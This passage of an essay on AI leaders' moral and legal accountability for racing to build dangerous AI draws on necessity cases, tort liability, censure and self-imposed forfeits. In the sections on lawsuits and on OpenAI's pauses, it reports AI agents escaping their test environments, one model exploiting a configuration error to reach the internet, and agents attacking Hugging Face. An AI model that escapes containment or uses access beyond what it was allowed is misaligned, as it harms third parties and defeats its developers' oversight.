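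Texas filed a similar suit on 23 October. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, calls the state's attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. Texas also wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reported that Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the case, was then running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. This weakens Paxton's standing to condemn Altman for racing, though it doesn't make the allegations false.

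Altman hasn't lost either case, and Tech Times expects the claims against him personally to face "real hurdles." If he did lose, he would be paying mainly for deceiving customers and selling an unsafe product, ordinary faults that courts can punish without any theory of dirty hands. The states mention the race as his motive, but they don't accuse him of exposing the whole world to a danger without its agreement.

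California's suit is closer to that accusation, but it names no executive. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape. Hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it didn't know until Hugging Face told it. Bonta sued two OpenAI entities and "Does 1–100," a placeholder that lets the state add defendants later. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the suit on 16 November, so the case has barely begun.

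Lawsuits like these give leaders a reason not to confess. Near the top of their complaint, Paxton's lawyers quote an old remark by Altman that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The nonprofits also use executives' own warnings against them. If a leader announced that he was wronging people by racing, the next plaintiff could quote an even more damaging statement, so his lawyers would urge him not to make it. Many American states have dealt with a similar problem in medicine by barring patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, though often the law protects only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. A legislature could protect AI leaders in the same way. But confessing would then be less of a burden for a leader, so he would have to accept some other burden as well.

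### Necessity in court

A racing leader who did break a law would presumably plead necessity, as two English sailors did in 1884. Their yacht, the *Mignonette*, sank in the South Atlantic, leaving its crew of four in an open boat with two tins of turnips. After nearly three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was seventeen and already very ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, agreed to the killing. The fourth man, Edmund Brooks, did not, but all three ate the body. A German ship rescued them four days later.

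Dudley freely told the authorities what he had done. According to A. W. Brian Simpson's *Cannibalism and the Common Law* (1984), seamen widely accepted that starving castaways might do this, and the public was largely on the men's side. Prosecutors charged Dudley and Stephens with murder. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they hadn't eaten the boy, and left the judges to decide whether that was a defence.

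The judges in *R v Dudley and Stephens* decided that necessity was no defence to murder. Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, objected that the defence "leaves to him who is to profit by it to determine the necessity." He admitted that people must often set standards they can't reach themselves, and that he might have given in to the same temptation. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

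No other legal case comes as close to condemning and sparing people at once. Levy asked how a punishment could also express honour for the person punished, and England did this by dividing the two tasks between institutions. The court upheld the rule against murder without weakening it for the next crew, and the Crown showed mercy to these men. The penalty was also determinate in Walzer's sense, because it ended after six months. Daschner's lenient conviction was similar, though there the court did both tasks itself.

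But the Dudley case isn't quite an example of dirty hands, because Coleridge didn't think killing the boy was right, and nobody thanked the men for it. The commutation was a response to how terribly they had suffered, which is a reason to excuse them in Austin's sense. Dudley also hadn't expected punishment, so he didn't accept it in advance as Walzer's ruler should.

The racing leader has a better case than Dudley in one respect, since he says he is saving the people he endangers. In other respects his case is worse. Dudley had been starving for weeks and couldn't leave the boat, while a company head can resign in comfort. Coleridge's objection about profit applies to both, but Dudley gained only his life, and the leader may gain billions. The Model Penal Code generally allows a defence of necessity, but not to someone who recklessly or negligently created the emergency and is charged with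 an offence of recklessness or negligence. A founder who carelessly helped start the race couldn't use the race to defend himself against such a charge.

Israel's Supreme Court took a different approach in 1999, in an interrogation case that resembles Walzer's example of the hidden bombs. In 1987, a government commission had relied on the criminal-law defence of necessity to conclude that the security service could use "moderate physical pressure" on suspects. Interrogators shook prisoners violently and tied them in painful positions. Nine judges, led by Aharon Barak, ruled that the service had no legal power to do this. An interrogator who used force to stop an imminent attack might still plead necessity if prosecutors charged him, but the government couldn't use that defence to authorise force in advance.

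Under this ruling, the interrogator must act at his own risk, much as an official does in Gross's model. In practice the risk was small. The court let the attorney general decide in advance when not to prosecute, and human rights groups complained for years afterwards that hundreds of abuse allegations had led to no prosecutions. A penalty that depends on a prosecutor's willingness to act may never come, especially when the government wanted the defendant to do what he did.

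The judges' distinction is more useful for AI than their remedy. Necessity is a plausible defence for a person who improvises in a crisis, but a much weaker one for an organisation that plans to do the same thing repeatedly. A company with a budget and a release schedule for racing resembles the security service with its approved methods.

Civil courts have a simpler way to deal with justified harm. In 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm struck. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they broke, and the waves threw it against the dock, damaging the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's highest court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner still had to pay $500 for the damage, because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense. The ruling gave legal form to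 the kind of moral remainder Nick recommends, since the shipowner had to repair the harm without being called a criminal. This worked because the damage was small and the shipowner could pay.

### Paying for near misses

Compensation is hard to rely on when a catastrophe would be too large for any company to pay for. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, Weil would make the company pay compensation plus an additional sum, called *punitive damages*. Courts would base this sum on the *uninsurable risk* the company took, meaning the risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for or insure against. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that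 requirement here. He would also hold companies liable for some AI accidents even if they had been careful, and require them to carry insurance.

In an example with invented numbers, a company is worth $100 billion and can't pay more than that. Its new model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $50 million, and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs them $1 trillion.

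| Outcome | Chance | Harm to others | Company pays now | Company pays under Weil's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10% | $50 million | $50 million | $90.05 billion |
| Disaster | 1% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Average over all outcomes | | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Under the present rule, the company expects to pay only a tenth of the harm it expects to cause, because $900 billion of the disaster would go unpaid. The disaster has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected shortfall is $9 billion. A court has to add $90 billion to the damages for each accident to recover that amount, because accidents happen 10% of the time. The company then expects to pay for all of the harm, and will build the model only if it benefits by at least that much.

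The extra damages are 1,800 times the compensation, which would trouble American courts. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Ten years earlier, however, it had upheld one that was 526 times the compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. Weil's proposal needs judges to give possible harm that much weight when the harm is extinction and nobody can measure its probability.

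His proposal would answer part of the worry about waiting for the outcome, because the company would pay after a near miss and before a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of event he means. Whatever the repairs cost, agents that escape from one company and break into another might do far more damage next time. But luck would still decide who pays. A company that takes the same risk and has no accident owes nothing, and if a system does something irreversible without warning, there will have been no near miss for the company to pay for.

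Weil mainly wants to give companies the right incentives, and the company would normally be the defendant. In the example, a co-founder with 1.4% of the company would lose about $1.3 billion from a $90 billion award, which is a real cost even to him. Other shareholders would lose the rest. Plaintiffs could also sue him individually if he had personally directed the dangerous work, as Florida alleges Altman did, but they would have little reason to because the company has far more money.

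Weil's damages could also become a fee for taking the risk. Because Weil doesn't require fault, the court wouldn't be telling the leader that he had done wrong. That avoids Levy's objection to punishing blameless people, but it also means the payment isn't a punishment in Walzer's sense. The victims might not mind, since most of them would surely prefer a company that builds fewer dangerous models to a chastened leader.

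### Opposing the law and accepting a penalty

A leader can say that he would accept a penalty while his company's lobbyists try to stop legislators from creating one. Whether that is hypocrisy depends on the law they oppose. Some liability laws are badly written, and a law that bound only careful companies might leave the race to careless ones.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047, a tougher California bill that preceded SB 53, is a mixed example. In July 2024 the company asked legislators to let the state penalise developers only after a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to dictate precautions in detail, which was a reasonable concern. But a penalty imposed only after a catastrophe may come too late for anyone to pay or collect it. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed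 its costs. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, but the penalty it risks under that law is small, equal to eight minutes' revenue.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court on Florida's behalf to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. His motion noted that the defendants had publicly called for restraint themselves: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier added that Altman could join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

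If Altman's claim of necessity is sound, he can fairly object that the injunction would give OpenAI's rivals the lead. He may also deny that he deceived anyone. But the objection about rivals doesn't apply to a penalty that he pays himself. A leader who means to accept punishment can therefore oppose an order to halt his company and still support a law that fines executives personally, forbids their companies to reimburse them, and applies before anyone knows how the race will end. If his lobbyists oppose that law too, he can't use competition to justify it.

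## Can public censure or a self-imposed penalty count?

Until a legislature passes such a law, people can still *censure* a leader, which means formally and publicly judging that he has done wrong, with or without imposing a further burden. Walzer came to the idea in *Just and Unjust Wars* when he asked what should happen to commanders who kill innocent people in a supreme emergency. He ruled out legal punishment and wanted some other way to assign and enforce blame, though he admitted that it was "radically unclear" what that could be.

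### What Britain withheld from Arthur Harris

Walzer's example is Britain's snub of Arthur Harris, the bomber commander. Britain gave peerages to other well-known commanders but not to Harris, so, Walzer writes, "not to honor was to dishonor." Walzer notes that a plaque in Westminster Abbey named the dead pilots of Fighter Command, but none named the bomber crews, who had died in far greater numbers. The crews also got no campaign medal of their own. Harris left resentfully for southern Africa.

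Walzer thought the refusal to honour Harris mattered because Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong. Without that admission, the refusal did at least a little to show that Britain still believed in the rules it had broken. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to tell the country what wrong had been done for the sake of its survival. Churchill could have praised the crews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done.

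Harris is an awkward example of dirty hands, as Walzer concedes. Walzer gives no date for the end of the supreme emergency, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it at roughly the close of 1941, two months before Harris took command. On that reading, every raid Harris ordered was simply wrong, not a justified wrong that he had to atone for. But British leaders apparently thought the bombing was necessary, so the case still shows how a country might treat someone who did something terrible that it wanted done.

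It also shows the weakness of censure by silence. Nobody told Harris or the public what he had done wrong. By some accounts he turned down a peerage in protest at the treatment of his crews, in which case the omission may not have been a judgment on him. Because nobody had stated a charge, he could be honoured later without anyone having to withdraw one. He accepted a lesser hereditary title in 1953, when Churchill was prime minister again, and the Queen Mother unveiled a statue of him in London in 1992.

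### Why Harris and not Churchill?

Harris didn't choose the policy. The Air Ministry made the morale of German civilians the main target on 14 February 1942, nine days before he took over (Lee, *Return from the Wilderness*). In January 1945 Churchill asked whether Berlin and other large cities in eastern Germany were now especially attractive targets. Within days Harris had instructions that named Dresden. Those who approved them included Churchill and the British chiefs of staff.

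After the raids on Dresden troubled the public, Churchill wrote a memorandum questioning the bombing of cities "for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts." Harris was furious. Churchill replaced the memorandum with a milder one, but he had begun to disown the policy.

Lee argues that responsibility rises with authority, so Churchill bears the most and the crews the least. He concludes that Harris was barely more to blame for Dresden than his crews, because he had no authority to refuse. That seems too generous. Harris had been able to spend months arguing with Charles Portal, the head of the air force, for bombing cities rather than oil plants, so he had some influence over what happened. But Lee is right that Churchill deserved more blame than Harris.

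Walzer agrees that Churchill deserved a full share of the blame, but says later critics can always correct the record. This isn't much of a remedy, since criticism can't hurt a dead prime minister. Meanwhile, other politicians could see that disowning the policy early was the way to escape blame.

People who blame one chief executive for the AI race risk making a similar mistake. Directors approve his budgets, investors supply the money, and officials urge him to beat China. In May 2025 a US Senate committee invited Altman to testify at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race." If the same senators later condemned him for racing, they would be doing roughly what Churchill did.

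But a chief executive's position is more like Churchill's than Harris's. Nobody ordered Amodei to compete at the frontier. The engineers who carry out his plans are closer to Harris, and they would have reason to complain if he blamed them for an accident. His own complaint would be that rival chief executives had done the same thing and escaped criticism. Harris's openness helped make him the scapegoat, and if critics mainly attack the leaders who speak openly about the danger, the others will learn to keep quiet. A fair censure would cover the heads of all the leading companies, name the directors and officials who pushed for speed, and specify what each of them decided.

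Walzer's chapter contains a useful standard for deciding how much to blame each leader. Walzer thinks it was unjust for the United States to hang the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 for atrocities by soldiers he could no longer control. We can demand serious efforts from a commander, he argues, but not success. In the case of the American massacre of villagers at My Lai, however, he says that senior officers should have to prove their innocence, since they had shaped the war in which the soldiers killed. That burden of proof would be unfair in a criminal trial, but it suits a public inquiry into the AI race. A leader would have to show what he had done to slow the race, and the inquiry wouldn't condemn him merely for failing.

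### What have critics condemned?

On 16 September 2025 a Senate subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for harming their children. Matthew Raine's sixteen-year-old son had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine recalled Altman's view that companies should release AI and learn from it while the stakes are low, and asked for whom the stakes were low. The hearing was about unsafe products, although Raine also accused OpenAI of rushing. Altman didn't testify. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers the same day, so the pressure probably affected the company, but Altman himself suffered little beyond embarrassment.

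Protesters condemned the race itself that same month. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and called on its managers and staff to stop and to repair the harm they had already done. Michaël Trazzi, who was fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, asked Demis Hassabis to promise publicly that he would halt frontier development if the other major companies did. A leader who races only for lack of assurance that rivals would stop should be glad to make that promise. But the protesters themselves bore nearly all the burden of the protests.

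People inside the industry had more influence a year later. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman told his staff about the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies. By then, former researchers' warnings had spread widely online and employees had resigned. Coxon's charge that the companies were gambling with people's lives was plainly about racing. A company head needs researchers, so he has reason to fear losing their respect. Still, it is hard to say how much the criticism changed Altman's mind, because OpenAI had also just disclosed security failures and had stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan for lack of computing power.

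The senators had the authority to hold a formal inquiry, but they were investigating something else. The people who condemned racing had no such authority. So none of these episodes was a formal judgment that a leader had wronged the public by racing.

### Can you censure a celebrity?

The same leaders receive much praise. *TIME* named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025 and put Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on a cover. A photograph in Lichtenberg's article shows Amodei with President Trump and other executives at a White House press briefing on 29 September 2026, weeks after he had called for a slower pace. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it filed the next month, but investors were not put off. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales.

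Censure can be combined with praise, as Walzer wanted when he imagined honouring and punishing a ruler for the same act. It may suit that purpose better than a fine, because one statement can express both judgments. A legislature could tell a leader that racing was the best thing he could do and that he still wronged people by not asking them. It could also call the act wrong without calling him blameworthy, which would avoid much of Levy's objection to punishment.

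Praise for the leader may outweigh the censure. In 1834 the US Senate censured President Andrew Jackson for withdrawing the government's money from the national bank. Jackson remained popular, and his supporters won control of the Senate. In 1837 they had the censure expunged, and the secretary of the Senate drew black lines around the entry in the official journal. A majority that admires an AI leader could also expunge a censure.

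Withholding an honour hurts only if the person expected it and someone has the power to withhold it. The British government could snub Harris because it controlled peerages. Nobody has that control over an AI leader's fame, which comes from investors, customers and journalists as well as governments. Critics might do better to withhold a kind of respect that he particularly wants. Universities can decline to give him honorary degrees, and talented researchers can refuse to work for him. Critics needn't deny his achievements. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for using AI to predict the structure of proteins, and someone could think he deserved it and still condemn him for racing.

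Even a fair and lasting censure doesn't mean that the leader has accepted anything, because he can sit through it and go back to work. If he publicly agrees with the judgment, he admits his wrong in words that other people chose. That makes it harder for him to understate it, but he would still have to give something up.

### Giving up pay

Executives sometimes penalize themselves. In January 2014, after Nintendo cut its sales forecasts, its president, Satoru Iwata, halved his pay for five months to take responsibility. The penalty was public and fixed in size and length. But Iwata set it himself, and he was mainly answering to shareholders for poor results.

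A founder who races to build AI would barely notice a pay cut, because his salary is tiny compared with the value of his shares. Some technology founders take a salary of one dollar a year, and people see this as a sign of wealth or confidence rather than a hardship. A founder who wants to give up something he would miss has to start with his shares.

### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values the pledges at about $79 billion, based on the last private share price. According to Zinner, Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, which made the pledges worth about $120 billion, or $17 billion per founder, assuming that none of them had sold any shares.

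The founders didn't offer their pledge as a penalty. Amodei explained it in his January essay by arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." That is a good reason to give money away, but it would apply equally to a founder who had wronged nobody.

The pledges would also make a poor penalty as they stand. Sataua reports that the company describes them in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. The founders chose the 80% figure themselves. They may give through private foundations, which would let them keep considerable influence over the money, and gifts of shares generally bring tax benefits in the United States. A founder can give away 98% of his shares and keep both his say in the vote that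 controls the company and a 2% remainder that would be worth more than $400 million at the November price.

The value of the pledges also rises with Anthropic's success, and it grew by about $40 billion between the last private sale and 20 November. A founder who wants his gift to do as much good as possible therefore has another reason to stay ahead in the race. That may be fine for philanthropy, but a penalty for racing shouldn't make racing more attractive.

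The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that Amodei has conceded that AI companies haven't always delivered on their promises. That is candid, but it is about the industry. For his gift to count as penance, he would have to say what he himself had done and to whom.

If the founders instead gave the money to people AI had harmed, and let them help decide how to use it, the gift would be much closer to the reparations Nick recommends. Anthropic already has a Public Benefit Fund that could make such payments. It holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, and Sataua writes that it may send money directly to particular groups. But the company set up the fund, and the founders own only about a tenth of the company, so other shareholders bear most of its cost. A founder could add his own shares to the fund and let outsiders decide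 how to spend the money.

### The OpenAI pause

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models, and on 23 October it said that training had resumed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This was the company's second such pause in three months. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and moved resources into safety.

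The September pause set OpenAI back, since the company abandoned the training run in which the breach had happened and had to start a new one. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were concerned about security. But *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, notes that customers could still use ChatGPT, so the company kept most of its income. Altman himself didn't lose anything in particular.

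OpenAI presented the pause as a safety measure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company had said its own safety rules required it to slow work on an earlier version of Astra. Pausing to fix a danger is the right thing to do, but it is not a penalty for having taken the risk earlier.

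Penance differs from philanthropy and precaution in its purpose, and so in what counts as enough.

| | Why the leader does it | When he has done enough |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | To do good with his money | When he decides to stop |
| Precaution | To make the next step safer | When the danger is under control |
| Penance | To answer for a wrong he has already done | When he has borne a burden that fits the wrong |

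A leader cannot turn a halt into a penance by making it longer than safety requires, because the extra time would be either harmful or something he already owed. Suppose he adds a month. If that lets a more dangerous rival overtake him, then by his own argument he has made everyone less safe. If he has enough of a lead to stop for the extra month safely, he had no need to go so fast, and he should have slowed down whether or not he owed a penalty. He should therefore halt as often as safety requires and accept a different penalty.

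### A forfeit that he can't take back

In 390, soldiers of the emperor Theodosius massacred thousands of people in Thessalonica after a mob there killed one of his commanders. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, refused Theodosius communion until he did public penance. Theodosius took off his imperial robes and wept in church, and Ambrose readmitted him to communion after some months.

The massacre wasn't a justified wrong, so Theodosius didn't have dirty hands in Walzer's sense. But he accepted a public penalty that someone else had set, and he was still emperor when it ended. Ambrose could impose it because he controlled something Theodosius badly wanted. Nobody has that kind of hold over an AI leader unless the leader gives it to them, which he can do by handing over some of his property in advance.

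Smokers in the Philippines have used a small version of this arrangement. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, 2010) describes a bank account into which smokers paid their own money for six months. Those who then passed a nicotine test got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Smokers who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't. But only 11% of those offered it signed up, which suggests that most people won't volunteer for a penalty, even to do something they may want to do.

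A racing leader could put most of his shares into an irrevocable trust. Before his company trained another model, an outside panel would decide how many of the shares he must forfeit if evaluators put the model above a stated level of danger. The trust would transfer those shares on the day training began, whatever happened afterwards, to a fund for the people he had exposed to the danger. He would also publish a statement of the wrong he was answering for. The company would lose no money or computing power, because the shares would only change owners.

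This differs from the smokers' account because the smokers wanted to stop smoking, whereas a leader who is right about his rivals ought to go on racing. He expects to pay the forfeit, and it should deter him only if he doesn't think the model is worth it.

The panel would have to set the forfeit high enough to leave him worse off. Suppose that a new model raises the company's share price by 25%. If the leader forfeits 10% of his shares, the rest are worth 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times his original stake, so he is 12.5% richer than before he trained the model. If the price rises by a fraction *g*, he has to forfeit

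*g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

of his shares just to end up where he started.

| Rise in the share price | Forfeit that cancels his gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 400% | 80% |

He ends up poorer than he was only if he forfeits more than these figures. Even an 80% gift may not be a sacrifice in this sense, because it cancels a fivefold rise in the share price (last row), and the founders' shares have risen by far more than that since they started the company.

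Since the panel can't know in advance how far the share price will rise, it should set a rule for the penalty instead of a fixed amount. For example, an executive might forfeit a twentieth of his shares when training begins, then give up as many more a year later as it takes to cancel his gain. The company would also have to promise not to replace the shares through a bonus, because that would in effect indemnify him.

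The leader shouldn't choose the panel. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* illustrates how a company normally handles such decisions. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. That may be a reasonable way to run a company, but a penalty doesn't count as punishment if the offender can reject it. A panel chosen by lot from several countries and advised by independent evaluators would have less reason to please the leader. It would also represent some of the people abroad who had no say in the race.

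Even if circumstances change, a promise the executive can't revoke would constrain him very little in an emergency, because the forfeit doesn't forbid him to train anything. If he urgently needs a new model to defend against an attack, he can build it and pay the forfeit.

### Would paying make him race more?

A leader who has given up a fortune may feel that he has earned the right to keep racing. Psychologists call this *moral licensing*, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. In an experiment reported in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin, 2009), researchers had students write stories about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, then asked them to pledge money to charity. Those who used flattering words pledged about $1 on average, and those who used unflattering words pledged about $5.

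The experiment had only 46 participants, and later evidence is weaker. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* and found a fairly small effect. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, the effect shrank and, by one method, disappeared.

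In *License to Ill*, Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) examined 49 large American companies and found that those that had behaved more responsibly tended to behave less responsibly later. The pattern was stronger where the chief executive liked to display his morality in public. This sounds uncomfortably like a founder who announces a huge gift, but the sample is small, and the study can't show that the good behaviour caused the bad.

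There is better evidence that a small penalty can backfire by leading people to treat it as a price. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of about $3. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to think of her time as something they could buy.

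A forfeit that took away everything a leader gained from a model would be much harder to treat as a cheap fee. But it might still ease his conscience, and a founder who cares more about power than money might think it worth paying. The panel could limit these problems by charging him separately for each model, refusing to let him pay in advance, and stating each time that the payment did not give him permission to race. It should also have no part in deciding whether a model is safe enough to train, since a panel that both approved models and collected forfeits for them would seem to be selling approval.
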